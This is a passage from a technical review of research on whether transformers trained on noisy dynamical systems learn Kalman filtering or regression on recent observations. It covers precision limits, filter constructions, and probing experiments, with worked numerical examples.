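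One such eigenvalue occurring four times requires 16 parameters. The study's example has seven state variables, four of them in a block with a repeated eigenvalue of 1 or 1.1. Least squares estimated only the top-left k × k corner of W. The errors grew with sequence length when k was below four and fell to near zero when k reached four.

The theorem suggests how many independent numbers a transformer must be able to extract from the context. It does not determine how many weights the transformer needs, because a transformer that estimates W in context keeps the estimate in its hidden states. Vladarean and colleagues' description of the theorem as a result about the capacity of transformers therefore needs qualifying.

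Ziemann and colleagues also state a lower bound on context length. Their example is a random walk observed with noise, in which the state changes by an independent random amount at each step. The predictor is a fixed weighted sum of the last h observations. According to the theorem, the average squared distance between its prediction and the Kalman filter's grows without limit unless h grows at least in proportion to log T.

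This cannot be correct as stated, because repeating the last observation uses only h = 1 and stays within a bounded average distance of the Kalman prediction. Both stay close to the current state. The logarithm does apply to a Kalman filter that drops everything older than h observations. If the filter's weights shrink by a factor ρ with each step into the past, the remaining weights add up to 1 − ρʰ instead of 1, so the prediction misses a fraction ρʰ of a state whose variance grows with T. For ρ = 0.5, keeping the squared error from this below the variance of one step takes 7 observations at T = 10,000 and 10 at T = 1,000,000. A network that rescales its weights to add up to 1 avoids this error.

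### The precision floor

Without noise, extra layers should keep improving the answer until rounding errors limit its accuracy. Liu, Grogan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models*, tested this by training standard softmax transformers with up to 64 layers on regression problems with 20 equations and five unknowns. At first, the error fell faster with depth than it does with steps of gradient descent, but there was little difference between 32 and 64 layers. The best mean squared error was about 10⁻⁸, while gradient descent can reach about 10⁻¹⁴, the limit of the 32-bit arithmetic they used.

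To find the cause, they split the algorithms into three operations: copying numbers between positions, applying a linear map, and multiplying two numbers from the data. Two-layer transformers learned the first two to an error of 10⁻⁸, but even eight-layer transformers reached only 10⁻⁶ on multiplication. They also proved that one softmax attention head cannot square its input exactly for all inputs.

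A softmax can approximate multiplication through exp(u) ≈ 1 + u, but shrinking u reduces the approximation error while making rounding errors larger relative to u. For u = 0.01, subtracting 1 from exp(u) gives 0.01005, which is 0.5% too large. For u = 0.0001, the result is only 0.005% too large, but rounding a 32-bit number near 1 can add an error of up to 0.00000006, which is 0.06% of u.

Replacing softmax is not enough to make a trained model more precise. Liu and colleagues used gated convolutions, layers that multiply and add without a softmax. With hand-chosen weights, these ran gradient descent to an error of about 10⁻¹³, but after ordinary training on the full regression task they were no more precise than transformers. The obstacle was training noise, which arises because each update uses a small random batch of problems. Once the loss is tiny, different batches produce conflicting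 changes to the weights.

Averaging updates and adjusting the learning rate according to how well the batches agreed reduced the noise in training. Three-layer networks then learned to compute one gradient to an error of 10⁻¹³, and applying such a network repeatedly solved the regression problems to about 10⁻¹². In a single pass, networks learned to compute at most four gradient steps, with an error of 10⁻¹⁰. Deeper networks trained stably only with layer normalization, which made small networks more than 1,000 times less precise. In a preliminary test on differential equations, 12-layer transformers had an error of about 10⁻⁴, while the network applied repeatedly reached about 10⁻¹⁰.

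Liu and colleagues conclude that standard transformers do not learn proper numerical algorithms. Their other main evidence is that multiplying the regression targets by ten raised a 12-layer transformer's squared error by a factor of 10⁸. With a fixed number of gradient descent steps from zero, the error would grow by a factor of 100. This result rules out an exact general solver, but not an approximate one. A network that runs gradient descent with approximate multiplication would also stop improving at some depth and could fail on inputs outside its training range.

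The floor matters little for most of the trajectories in this field. With noisy data, the least-squares error of order 1/T is far larger than 10⁻⁸ at every context length the studies used. Even without noise, the four-layer oscillator network had an error of 0.00035, so something other than this floor limited its accuracy.

### Correlated examples and effective context length

Neighboring states in a trajectory resemble each other, so each new state may add less information than an independent example would. Letey, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Correlations Change In-Context Learning*, measured this effect in regression. Their contexts contain ℓ pairs of inputs and outputs, and the inputs are correlated along the sequence. If the final input, the query, is independent of the rest, the correlated context works as well as a shorter one with independent pairs. For linear attention,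 its effective length is

ℓ_eff = ℓ (1 + ν)/(k₂ + ν)

Here ν is the variance of the noise in the outputs, and k₂ is the sum of a position's squared correlations with every position, including itself, averaged over all positions. Independent inputs give k₂ = 1, and correlation makes k₂ larger.

Each context in the experiments had 128 pairs with 32 input variables, and ν was 0.01. The correlation between positions a and b was exp(−|a − b|/ξ). For ξ = 5, k₂ is about 4.97, so the 128 pairs are equivalent to about 26 independent ones, fewer than the number of unknown weights. For ξ = 2, they are equivalent to about 60. The formula also approximated the results of trained softmax networks well, but it assumes that correlations fade quickly compared with the length of the context. When they last about as long as the context, the error varies too much between contexts for the theory to predict it.

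Correlation between the query and the context instead reduced the error in every architecture, but only modestly with linear attention and much more with softmax. Letey and colleagues call this an architectural mismatch. They suggest that softmax can give more weight to the most informative examples for a given query, while linear attention can only use averages over the whole context. A trajectory always has this kind of correlation, because the query is the latest state. Results from linear attention may therefore underestimate what standard transformers can do with trajectories.

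The formula for effective length does not carry over easily to trajectories. Its k₂ measures how much the covariance of the inputs in one context differs from the long-run covariance. Full least squares can correct for this difference, but a single linear layer cannot. For a stable system with one variable, the least-squares estimate of w has variance about (1 − w²)/T, and the state has variance σ²/(1 − w²). Their product, about σ²/T, is the extra prediction error from not knowing w. This error does not depend on w, so in a long trajectory, correlation should not increase the error of a network that carries out the full fit.

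## Could a transformer run a Kalman filter?

When observations are exact, a network can use a few past ones to make up for the variables it does not observe. But if a camera slightly misreads a mass's position each time, two readings give only a rough estimate of its velocity. Older readings help average out the errors, but they describe earlier states, so a predictor has to carry them forward with W before combining them with the newest one. If random disturbances also push the mass, readings become less useful with age. The best weighting of old and new readings then depends on how large the disturbances are compared with the measurement errors.

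Noise also biases the plain least-squares fit. Suppose a system has one state variable and W = 0.9, and the measurement noise has the same variance as the state. Fitting each observation to the one before gives a multiplier of 0.45, however long the trajectory, because half the variation in the observations is noise. This multiplier is the best one for predicting from a single observation, but the system itself multiplies the state by 0.9 at each step.

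### Predict, then correct

Kalman (1960), in *A New Approach to Linear Filtering and Prediction Problems*, introduced the standard solution for a system whose equations are known. The filter carries two things from step to step: an estimate x̂ of the state, and a covariance matrix P that describes the uncertainty of the estimate. With one state variable, P is simply the variance of the error. The filter first predicts:

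x̂⁻(t) = W x̂(t−1)

P⁻(t) = W P(t−1) Wᵀ + Q

The raised minus marks values from before the observation at time t arrives. Q is the covariance of the noise in the state's motion, which adds uncertainty at every step. The filter then corrects its prediction:

K(t) = P⁻(t) Cᵀ [C P⁻(t) Cᵀ + R]⁻¹

x̂(t) = x̂⁻(t) + K(t) [y(t) − C x̂⁻(t)]

P(t) = [I − K(t) C] P⁻(t)

R is the covariance of the measurement noise, and C is the matrix that turns states into observations. The bracket in the second line is the difference between the actual observation and the expected one. The gain K determines how far this difference moves the estimate. (Q and K are the usual letters in filtering and have nothing to do with queries and keys.)

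As an example, suppose W, C, Q, R and the starting variance all equal 1, and the starting estimate is 0. The prediction leaves the estimate at 0 and raises the variance to 2, so the gain is 2/(2 + 1) = 0.667. If the first observation is 3, the estimate moves two thirds of the way to it, reaching 2, and the variance falls to 0.667. The next prediction raises the variance to 1.667, so the gain is 1.667/2.667 = 0.625. If the second observation is also 3, the estimate becomes 2 + 0.625 × 1 = 2.625. After a few more steps, the gain settles at 0.618.

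The observations play no part in calculating the gain. For a known system with constant matrices, one can therefore work out the final gain in advance and use it from the start, with little loss after the first few steps. In the example, this gives

x̂(t) = 0.382 x̂(t−1) + 0.618 y(t)

Replacing x̂(t−1) with its own formula, and repeating this for each earlier estimate, turns the estimate into a weighted sum of observations, with weights 0.618, 0.236, 0.090, 0.034 and so on. The latest four observations account for 98% of the total weight. In *Two-Layer Linear Auto-Regressive Models Estimate Latent States*, Sattar, Choi and colleagues (2026) prove more generally that the part of the estimate that a window of recent observations misses shrinks exponentially with the length of the window.

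One attention head could produce the weights in this example if its score fell by 0.96 with each step into the past, because exp(−0.96) is about 0.38. With several state variables, each step back generally needs its own matrix rather than a single number, so one such head is not enough.

### A softmax layer for one known system

Goel and Bartlett (2023), in *Can a Transformer Represent a Kalman Filter?*, chose a construction that ignores the order of past observations. They start from the filter with a constant gain, written as a rule for s(t), the prediction of the state at time t from earlier observations:

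s(t+1) = (W − GC) s(t) + G y(t), where G = WK

Their layer reads the last H pairs of predictions and observations, where the predictions are its own earlier outputs. From each pair it calculates a candidate c(i), using the right-hand side of this rule. It then outputs a weighted average of the candidates, with weights proportional to

exp(−β ‖c(i) − c(t)‖²)

Here c(t) is the newest candidate, which is the estimate the Kalman rule would give. Statisticians call this kind of average a Gaussian kernel smoother. With the constant gain of 0.618, the observations 3 and 3 give the candidates 1.854 and 2.562. The layer's average of the two is 2.295 for β = 1 and 2.558 for β = 10, so a large β brings the average close to the newest candidate.

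Softmax attention can reproduce these weights exactly, even though it compares vectors by dot products rather than distances. The squared distance between u and v is ‖u‖² − 2u·v + ‖v‖², which contains only products of their entries. If every input vector also lists the squares and pairwise products of its entries, a suitable matrix in the attention layer turns the dot product into this squared distance. The length of the input vectors then grows with the square of the total number of state and measured variables.

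The error stays bounded because each step adds only a limited error and earlier errors shrink. An old candidate adds little error because it gets almost no weight if it is far from the newest one, and barely changes the output if it is close. Its weight times its distance from the newest candidate is at most 1/√(2eβ), with e ≈ 2.718, so one step can move the output at most H/√(2eβ) away from c(t). Earlier errors then pass through W − GC, which shrinks them toward zero. In the example, each step multiplies the previous error by 0.382, so the total error is at most 1/(1 − 0.382), or about 1.6, times the largest error from a single step, however long the trajectory.

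For H = 10 and a guaranteed error of at most 0.01, the theorem requires β to be about 480,000 in this example. At that value, the layer gives almost no weight to any candidate that differs noticeably from the newest. With H = 1, the layer is exactly the constant-gain filter. The older pairs therefore contribute nothing useful. The theorem is best read as showing that softmax need not ruin the recursion, which was the doubt Goel and Bartlett set out to address. Their proof also works for any other gain that makes errors die out, so it is not specific to the Kalman filter.

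A bigger limitation is that the layer needs its own past state estimates as input. The forecasting networks in the earlier experiments receive only observations, so they would have to compute and pass on these estimates internally.

### A recursion for any system in the prompt

Akram and Vikalo designed their construction for systems that change from one sequence to the next. The prompt begins with W, Q and the variance σ² of the measurement noise, then alternates between a measurement vector c(t), which serves as C at time t, and the observation y(t). The network has to calculate the gain because it cannot store one gain for all systems. In their experiments c(t) also changes at every step, so the gain never converges to a fixed value.

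With one measured variable, C P⁻ Cᵀ + R is a single number, and the matrix inverse in the gain becomes a division. The whole update then consists of multiplications, divisions, additions and transpositions (swapping a matrix's rows and columns). For the first observation in the example, the operations are:

| Operations | Quantity | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply | Predicted state, W x̂ | 0 |
| Transpose, multiply twice, add | Predicted variance, W P Wᵀ + Q | 1 + 1 = 2 |
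| Transpose, multiply twice, add | Variance of the observation around its expected value, c P⁻ cᵀ + σ² | 2 + 1 = 3 |
| Divide | Gain | 2/3 |
| Multiply, subtract | Observed minus expected value | 3 − 0 = 3 |
| Multiply, add | New estimate | 0 + 2 = 2 |
| Multiply twice, subtract | New variance | 2 − 1.333 = 0.667 |

These 17 operations need space to store their partial results, so Akram and Vikalo add blocks of zeros to the input. They also add an identity matrix, which serves as the starting covariance and which each update overwrites. For the next observation, the algorithm moves to the next columns of the input and repeats the operations.

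Akyürek and colleagues had already proved that a single transformer layer can copy, multiply, divide or add blocks of numbers. The attention heads fetch the numbers, and the MLP does the multiplying. Its activation function, GeLU, is a smooth curve that bends near zero, and for small x and y

√(π/2) [GeLU(x + y) − GeLU(x) − GeLU(y)] ≈ xy

For x = y = 0.1, this gives 0.00988 instead of 0.01. For x = y = 1, it gives 0.34 instead of 1, so the construction shrinks the numbers before multiplying and enlarges the product afterward. Shrinking them more makes the result more accurate but magnifies rounding errors, as it does when softmax is used to multiply. The construction divides using layer normalization, much as Hagiwara's regression network does.

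If the system has several measured variables with independent noise, the network can process them one at a time, using one division for each instead of a matrix inverse. This makes the calculation longer.

The layout, if read literally, does not suit the GPT-2-style networks that Akram and Vikalo trained. Information in those networks flows only from earlier positions to later ones, but the algorithm writes results from new observations into scratch blocks at the start of the input. Keeping the scratch space in the hidden state of the current position would solve this. With eight state variables, the algorithm's five square matrices take up 320 numbers, and each hidden state in the trained networks held 512.

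### Estimating the one-step map as well

Akram and Vikalo extend the construction to prompts that leave out W. They use the dual Kalman filter, a 1996 method by Wan and Nelson that alternates between two filters. One estimates the state using the current guess for W, and the other estimates W by treating its entries as a hidden state that never changes. A Kalman filter can estimate W this way because, given x̂(t−1), the expected observation c(t) W x̂(t−1) is linear in the entries of W.

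Suppose the guess for W in the example is 1, with variance 1, when the second observation arrives. The previous estimate is 2, so the expected observation is 2 and the actual one is 3. For the second filter, the noise variance is 2, because both the disturbance to the state and the measurement error affect the observation. Its gain is 2/(2² + 2) = 0.333, so the guess rises from 1 to 1.333. (These numbers follow the paper's equations. Its pseudocode differs slightly: it uses the new state estimate instead of the previous one and adds only the measurement noise.)

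The second filter treats the state estimate as exact, so an error in one filter can feed into the other, and the combination is not optimal as the Kalman filter is. The combination also takes much more memory. With two state variables, the covariance matrix for the entries of W has only 16 entries. With eight, W has 64 entries and the covariance matrix has 4,096, eight times the size of the hidden state. The prompt still has to supply c(t), Q and σ², none of which the network receives in the usual forecasting task.

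### How many layers the recursion needs

The two constructions make very different assumptions:

| | One known system | System in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| System's matrices | Stored in the weights | Part of the input |
| Gain | Constant, calculated beforehand | Recalculated at every step |
| Past state estimates | Part of the input | Computed inside the network |
| Measured variables | Any number | One, or several with independent noise |
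| Layers | One, applied again at each time step | More for every time step |

The last row matters most for trained networks. A transformer processes all positions in parallel, so an estimate finished in layer 5 at one position can reach the next position in layer 6 at the earliest. Unrolling the recursion therefore takes at least one layer per observation. If each of the 17 operations takes a layer, 40 observations need 680 layers. Akram and Vikalo trained 32-layer networks on contexts of up to 40 observations, so those networks cannot have run the full recursion one observation at a time, even if each layer did a whole update.

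They could still have computed the same estimates in another order. Särkkä and García-Fernández (2019), in *Temporal Parallelization of Bayesian Smoothers*, show how to rearrange filtering so that the number of sequential steps grows with the logarithm of the trajectory's length. In the scalar example, one update changes the variance from P to

(P + 1)/(P + 2)

The coefficients form the matrix [[1, 1], [1, 2]], and multiplying such matrices combines the updates. Its square, [[2, 3], [3, 5]], represents (2P + 3)/(3P + 5). Starting from P = 1, this gives 5/8 = 0.625, the variance after two updates. Squaring again covers four updates. Forty observations would need six rounds, which leaves about five layers per round in a 32-layer network.

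*Kalman Linear Attention* (Shaj, Barker and colleagues, 2026) builds a layer around this idea. The layer runs an exact Kalman filter in parallel on each channel of the hidden state, using inverse variances and ignoring correlations between channels. It shows that the filter suits parallel hardware, but because it replaces attention, it does not show that a standard softmax network carries out the same rearrangement.

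### What training finds is a separate question

Neither construction shows that training produces weights that run a filter. Goel and Bartlett leave the question to future work, and Akram and Vikalo call their derivations "proofs of representability". The same limit applies to *Transformers Can Solve Non-Linear and Non-Markovian Filtering Problems in Continuous Time* (2023), which covers a broader class of systems.

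Theorems about training exist for simpler cases. *Training Dynamics of Softmax Self-Attention* (Goel, Soltanolkotabi and Bartlett, 2026) proves that a specially designed training method brings a softmax attention network with any number of layers close to the best possible error. The task is linear regression on independent examples from one fixed rule, so the network doesn't filter or have to infer a new rule from its context.

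Sattar and colleagues come closer to filtering, though with a two-layer linear network instead of a transformer. They train it on one long trajectory from a single system. The first layer compresses a window of past observations and known control inputs into a short vector, and the second predicts several future observations from it. They prove that, at the lowest training loss, this vector approximates the Kalman filter's state estimate up to a change of coordinates, with an error that shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the trajectory's length. The training loss also has no local minima in which gradient descent could get stuck. So a network trained only to predict future observations can learn to approximate a filter's estimates without being given the equations, at least when its weights only have to fit one system.

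The change of coordinates is unavoidable because replacing the state x with Sx, for any invertible matrix S, and adjusting the system's matrices to match leaves every observation the same. With a single system, the network uses one set of coordinates, which a linear probe can translate. A transformer that infers each system from observations alone could use different coordinates for different systems, so one linear probe fitted across all of them might fail to find the state even if the network were tracking it perfectly. Akram and Vikalo's setting avoids this problem because the prompt includes W and c(t), which fix the coordinates. This makes it a better place to look for a filter inside a trained network.

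## Do trained transformers filter, or fit a regression on recent observations?

Trained transformers come close to the Kalman filter's accuracy on noisy, partly observed systems. They may not need a filter to do so, because a regression on the last few observations often predicts almost as well without estimating the state or its uncertainty.

### Matching the filter on unfamiliar systems

Balim and colleagues trained a network that performed as well as the filter after about 20 observations of a system that was not in its training data. They drew the entries of the matrix W uniformly between 0 and 1, then scaled it so that its largest eigenvalue was 0.95. The state noise and the measurement noise each had a variance of 0.01.

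Although these systems have ten state variables, the network mostly has to track one slowly changing quantity, and it gets five measurements at every step. A 10 × 10 matrix whose entries average 0.5 has one eigenvalue near 5, and the others usually have magnitudes of about 1 or less. After the scaling, one pattern in the state keeps 95% of its size from step to step, while the other nine shrink to about a fifth of their size or less.

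The network had more trouble matching the filter when W was upper triangular (all zeros below the diagonal), with diagonal entries between −0.95 and 0.95. Balim and colleagues attribute this to slow mixing, in which old disturbances affect the observations for a long time, and suggest longer contexts. But these matrices also have ten eigenvalues spread over the whole range, so there is more to learn about each system, and the experiment does not separate the two explanations.

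Two other results count against an exact textbook procedure. In one experiment, the noise at each step was the sum of the five most recent random draws, so it was correlated over time. A network trained on such data predicted better than a Kalman filter that treated the noise as independent, so it was not running that filter. Regression on past observations picks up such correlations automatically, but a filter that includes the recent noise in its state would too.

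In the other experiment, Balim and colleagues trained with a noise variance of 0.1 and tested with different variances. The predictions got worse, especially when the noise was stronger. All their systems start at zero, so if both kinds of noise grow by the same factor, every trajectory is a scaled-up version of one with the original noise. The filter's gain and the least-squares coefficients stay the same, and the predictions grow in proportion. A network that carried out either method exactly should therefore have performed as well relative to the filter as it did at the training variance.

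Balim and colleagues also prove a bound on how far the trained network's error exceeds the lowest error its architecture allows. The bound's main term shrinks like 1/√(MT), where M is the number of training systems and T is the trajectory length. The bound holds whatever algorithm the network learns.

### When the prompt describes the system

Akram and Vikalo gave their 32-layer networks more information by including the noise covariances, the measurement vectors c(t) and W in the prompt. The systems had eight state variables and, in most experiments, one measured variable. The training contexts gradually grew from 10 observations to 40.

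They built W in two ways. The first mixes the identity matrix with a random orthogonal matrix, so some states may never decay to zero. With these matrices, the predictions were closest to the Kalman filter's. The second produces symmetric matrices with eigenvalues between −1 and 1. With these, the predictions resembled those of stochastic gradient descent in short contexts and approached the filter's as the context grew. A network trained to output the state itself also converged to the filter's estimates. The predictions still matched the filter's with two measured variables, with known control inputs, and for forecasts up to five steps ahead.

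The comparison also included stochastic gradient descent, ridge regression and ordinary least squares, which all treat the state as a constant and fit it to the pairs c(t), y(t). The network's outputs differed from theirs, which shows that it accounts for how the state changes over time, but a regression can also do this.

Fixed weights on past observations would not work here, because c(t) changes at every step and the best weights change with it. But a network could calculate the right weights for each prompt without any recursion:

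x̂(t) = Σₓᵧ Σᵧᵧ⁻¹ y

Here y is the list of all observations so far, Σᵧᵧ is their covariance matrix, and Σₓᵧ is their covariance with the current state. Both matrices can be computed from the prompt. With Gaussian noise, this formula gives exactly the Kalman estimate. It requires inverting Σᵧᵧ, which attention layers can approximate by repeated multiplication. A network that matches the filter therefore isn't necessarily updating an estimate one observation at a time.

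Akram and Vikalo then left the noise covariances out of the prompt, which made little difference. They suggest that the network may infer the covariances. The network may not need to, since a rough guess is often good enough. For a random walk with disturbances and measurement errors of equal variance, a filter that assumes half the true disturbance variance has a squared prediction error only 2% higher than one that uses the true value.

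When they left out W as well, the predictions were closest to those of stochastic gradient descent. With two state variables instead of eight, the predictions approached those of a Kalman filter that was still given all the parameters. The number of unknowns helps explain the difference. With eight variables, the two ways of building W leave 29 and 36 free numbers, which the network has to infer from at most 40 noisy observations. With two variables, they leave only two or three.

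The resemblance to stochastic gradient descent does not mean that the network ran it. The version in the comparison starts from zero with a learning rate of 0.01, so its early predictions are small. Even if the state never changed, this version would recover on average only 18% of the state after 10 observations and 55% after 40. When the observations leave the state uncertain, the network should also make small predictions, and this alone can make the two agree.

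In a last test, Akram and Vikalo also removed the measurement vectors, and the error rose sharply. The increase was unavoidable if the vectors were still random at every step. Their average is zero, so without c(t) the best prediction of the next observation is always zero.

### Nonlinear systems and larger networks

Most nonlinear systems have no exact filter that is practical to compute. The extended Kalman filter replaces the nonlinear rule at each step with a linear approximation around the current estimate. A particle filter simulates many possible states and gives more weight to those that fit the observations. With enough simulated states, its predictions approach the best possible ones.

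Akram and Vikalo's main nonlinear test used the rule x(t+1) = W tanh(2x(t)) plus noise, with two state variables and two measured variables. A 16-layer network had about the same error as both filters. The result broadly held when they replaced tanh with a sine or a sigmoid, and when they used eight state variables.

They varied the size of the network on the same task, with 40 observations in the context. The table gives the mean squared difference between the network's predictions and those of each method:

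| Layers | Hidden state size | Extended Kalman | Particle filter | Gradient descent (rate 0.01) | Gradient descent (rate 0.05) | Ridge (penalty 0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 512 | 1.028 | 0.990 | 0.266 | 1.001 | 0.746 |
| 2 | 512 | 0.245 | 0.227 | 0.243 | 0.181 | 0.169 |
| 4 | 512 | 0.125 | 0.108 | 0.360 | 0.180 | 0.245 |
| 8 | 512 | 0.053 | 0.034 | 0.397 | 0.192 | 0.289 |
| 16 | 512 | 0.053 | 0.034 | 0.427 | 0.220 | 0.319 |
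| 8 | 8 | 1.068 | 1.041 | 0.283 | 1.036 | 0.793 |
| 8 | 32 | 0.152 | 0.130 | 0.314 | 0.126 | 0.214 |
| 8 | 64 | 0.104 | 0.087 | 0.366 | 0.170 | 0.263 |
| 8 | 256 | 0.060 | 0.046 | 0.411 | 0.215 | 0.310 |

The smallest networks are closest to gradient descent or ridge regression, and the larger ones are closest to the particle filter. One would expect this from any network that gets better at the task, since the particle filter comes closest of these methods to the best possible predictor. Going from 8 to 16 layers brings no further gain. The remaining difference of 0.034 is not trivial, given that the measurement noise has a variance of only about 0.01 per variable.

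The network had a lower error than both filters when tracking a target that moves in a plane and turns at an unknown rate, using noisy observations of its distance and direction. This means that the two filters, which are approximate, fell short of the optimum. The network may also have benefited from learning the typical track during training, since every simulated target started with nearly the same position, velocity and turn rate.

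Balim and colleagues report a similar result for simulated drones of unknown mass and size, where their network clearly outperformed the extended Kalman filter. Again, the comparison is with an approximate filter, so it provides little evidence about whether the network filters.

### Why a steady filter is almost a regression

Once the gain is constant, the filter's prediction s(t) of the state follows the rule that Goel and Bartlett used, in which G = WK:

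s(t+1) = (W − GC) s(t) + G y(t)

Now replace s(t) with its own formula, and repeat this until the latest k observations appear:

s(t+1) = G y(t) + (W − GC) G y(t−1) + … + (W − GC)ᵏ⁻¹ G y(t−k+1) + (W − GC)ᵏ s(t−k+1)

Multiplying by C turns this into a forecast of the next observation. Every term except the last is a fixed matrix times a recent observation. Without the last term, the filter is a window regression, which predicts the next observation as a fitted linear combination of the last few. The last term contains the influence of everything older and shrinks exponentially as k grows. In the one-variable example with a gain of 0.618, each step multiplies it by 0.382, so about 0.8% is left after five steps.

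As in the noiseless case, the coefficients can be estimated without knowing W or C, by a least-squares fit of each observation to the k before it. Tsiamis and Pappas (2019), in *Finite Sample Analysis of Stochastic System Identification*, describe such a fit as a "data-driven" Kalman filter. They bound its error by the sum of a noise term, which for stable systems scales roughly as √(k/N) for N observations, and a truncation term, which comes from ignoring older observations and shrinks with (W − GC)ᵏ. Increasing k therefore reduces the truncation term but adds coefficients to fit. Both terms stay small if k grows in proportion to log N.

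Kozdoba, Marecek and colleagues (2018) prove in *On-Line Learning of Linear Dynamical Systems* that the influence of old observations fades exponentially whenever random disturbances reach every direction of the state, even if W makes the state grow. They also show that this can fail without the disturbances. If the state is constant, for example, the best forecast is eventually the average of all past observations, which weights old and new ones equally.

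The relative size of the disturbances thus determines how much a short window loses. For a random walk observed with measurement errors of variance 1, the long-run values are:

| Variance of the disturbances | Steady gain | Influence left after 5 observations | Window that leaves under 1% | Extra squared error of the best 5-observation rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.618 | 0.8% | 5 | under 0.01% |
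| 0.01 | 0.095 | 61% | 47 | 11% |
| 0.0001 | 0.010 | 95% | 461 | 19% |

Balim and colleagues' systems resemble the top row because their two kinds of noise had equal variances. By a rough calculation, the influence of the past in their main experiment shrinks about fivefold with each additional observation, so the last two or three observations contain nearly all the information the filter uses. One of their comparison methods was a regression on the last two observations, which has ten coefficients for each measured variable and needs about a dozen observations to determine them. The transformer's delay of about 20 observations would be consistent with such a regression, but inferring a filter's matrices also takes time.

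Systems with small disturbances would make a better test. In the middle row, a plain regression would need 47 coefficients to come close to the filter, far too many to fit from a trajectory of 50 observations. The filter for this system depends on only one number, the gain. A network that matched the filter on such short trajectories would have to use a method with fewer free parameters than the regression.

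One could also change a single old observation and measure how much the prediction moves. In Akram and Vikalo's set-up, lowering the disturbance variance stated in the prompt, with the observations unchanged, should increase the influence of old observations. A regression with a fixed short window would not show this increase. However, the test cannot show that the network uses a recursion, because the formula with Σₓᵧ and Σᵧᵧ would produce the same effect.

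### What one attention layer learns from a window

Vladarean and colleagues studied a single layer of linear attention that suggests how attention might carry out the regression. Their noisy systems have one measured variable, and W and C change from sequence to sequence. The layer receives overlapping windows of k observations, each paired with the next observation, and has to predict the last observation in the sequence. They show that an extra attention layer with k + 1 heads could assemble these windows from the raw sequence.

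For k = 1, the best layer provably takes one gradient step from zero on the least-squares error, so it predicts

ŷ(T) = η [average of y(i) y(i+1)] y(T−1)

The learning rate η is the same for every system in the family.

A regression on only the latest observation cannot match the filter, even with perfectly fitted coefficients. If W = 0.9 and the state and measurement noise both have variance 1, the best prediction from one observation has a mean squared error of 1.595, compared with 1.492 from two observations and 1.436 from the full filter. The theorem therefore covers a much weaker predictor than the one needed to explain how deep transformers match the filter.

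For longer windows, the best weights are unknown, but Vladarean and colleagues prove that the equations those weights must satisfy have zeros in a checkerboard pattern. Replacing W with −W reverses the sign of the average product of two observations an odd number of steps apart. Since W and −W are equally likely in these systems, these products average to zero over the whole family, which produces the zeros in the equations. Weight matrices with a matching checkerboard pattern preserve this pattern.

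They do not prove that the best weights have this form, but it appeared when they trained layers on sequences of 30 observations from systems with five state variables. The checkerboard appeared for windows of up to four observations in two families of systems and up to three in another. In a fourth family, with non-symmetric matrices, it was clear for windows of two observations but less clear for three. All four families use matrices with real eigenvalues, which excludes systems that oscillate like a spring.

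Vladarean and colleagues compare the trained layers with the preconditioned conjugate gradient method. This is a faster relative of gradient descent that chooses each new direction so as not to undo earlier progress. Let g be the gradient of the least-squares error at zero, H its matrix of second derivatives, and B the matrix that rescales the problem. Two steps from zero give the coefficients

θ = τ₁ BHBg + τ₂ Bg

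where the numbers τ₁ and τ₂ depend on the data. The trained layer instead computes

θ = BHq + ξ₁ Bg + ξ₂ r

with B, q, r and ξ₁ fixed by training and ξ₂ dependent on the data. The terms with Bg agree up to a factor. To compare BHBg with BHq, Vladarean and colleagues measured the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for identical directions. For a window of four, it was 0.88 in one family and 0.93 in another. They interpret r as a correction like those in generalized versions of the method.

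This evidence is weak. BHBg multiplies two quantities that depend on the context, H and g, while BHq contains only H. A single layer of linear attention cannot compute the product of H and g, so it cannot carry out two true conjugate gradient steps. The measurement also averaged H and g over 16,000 sequences, so it does not show how the layer adapts to any one system.

Averaging also makes a high cosine more likely. The checkerboard leaves both vectors with only two nonzero entries, and the cosine between two random directions in a plane has an absolute value of at least 0.88 almost a third of the time. In the published weights, B also pushes most such vectors toward a single line, which makes a high cosine even more likely. Vladarean and colleagues call these results preliminary.

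They suggest that regression on a window of recent observations could explain why Balim and colleagues' transformers match the Kalman filter. The mathematics of the steady-state Kalman filter makes this plausible, and a deeper network could get much closer to a full least-squares fit than one layer can. But their experiments do not include a deep softmax network, so the explanation remains a hypothesis.

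### Looking for a filter inside the network

Finding the Kalman filter's state estimate in a network's activations would not prove that the network runs the filter. The two-layer linear network of Sattar and colleagues is designed to perform a regression on a window of recent data, with no recursion and no calculation of uncertainty. Yet with a window of ten past observations and control inputs, a linear map from its middle layer recovered the Kalman estimates with an average R² of at least 0.998 on random systems and about 0.98 on an aircraft model with ten state variables.

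The closest probing study of transformers leads to a similar conclusion. In *Emergent Latent-State Computation under Stochastic Volatility*, Huang and Wang (2026) trained small networks to predict the squared returns of six simulated assets. The hidden state is the volatility, the typical size of an asset's price movements. Each input vector contained one asset's last 21 returns, so the window of recent observations was built into the input. A linear probe recovered the logarithm of the next volatility with a median R² of 0.91 from the transformers and 0.90 from MLPs, which have no attention.

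When volatility changed slowly, most of this information came from a learned linear map of the 21 returns followed by a normalization. Removing the probe's direction just after the normalization made volatility much harder to decode from later stages. The computation is a fixed function of the 21-return window, although Huang and Wang call it an explicit latent-state filter. They trained on one process at a time, so the networks did not have to infer a new system from the context.

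Finding the filter's error covariance P, or the gain computed from it, inside a transformer would be better evidence of filtering, because the Kalman recursion has to calculate both and a window regression doesn't need them. No published study seems to have looked for either in a transformer trained on linear systems, and Akram and Vikalo leave the study of internal representations to future work.

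Their prompts would suit such a search. P keeps changing because c(t) changes at every step, and it depends on the measurement vectors but not on the observations. Two prompts that differ only in their observations should therefore lead to the same encoded P. A probe would need to control for position, since P usually falls as observations accumulate and a network could encode position instead. Comparing prompts of the same length with different measurement vectors would separate P from position.

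An intervention would then test whether the network uses P. In the random walk example with an observation of 3 at each step, the second gain is 0.625 and the second estimate is 2.625. If an intervention after the first observation raised the encoded variance from 0.667 to 3, the second gain should rise to 0.8 and the second estimate to 2.8. The third gain should be 0.643 instead of 0.619, because the network would carry the changed variance forward. We would not expect this sequence of changes from a network that calculated its weights all at once from Σₓᵧ and Σᵧᵧ.

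*Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) describes similar tests for transformers trained on hidden Markov models, where the hidden state takes one of a few discrete values. One test replaces an activation with the typical activation for a chosen state and compares the network's output with the exact prediction for that state. Another swaps activations between sequences to see whether the effect depends on whether they come from the same state. P is continuous, so the corresponding experiment would set it to a range of values and check each new prediction against the Kalman formula.

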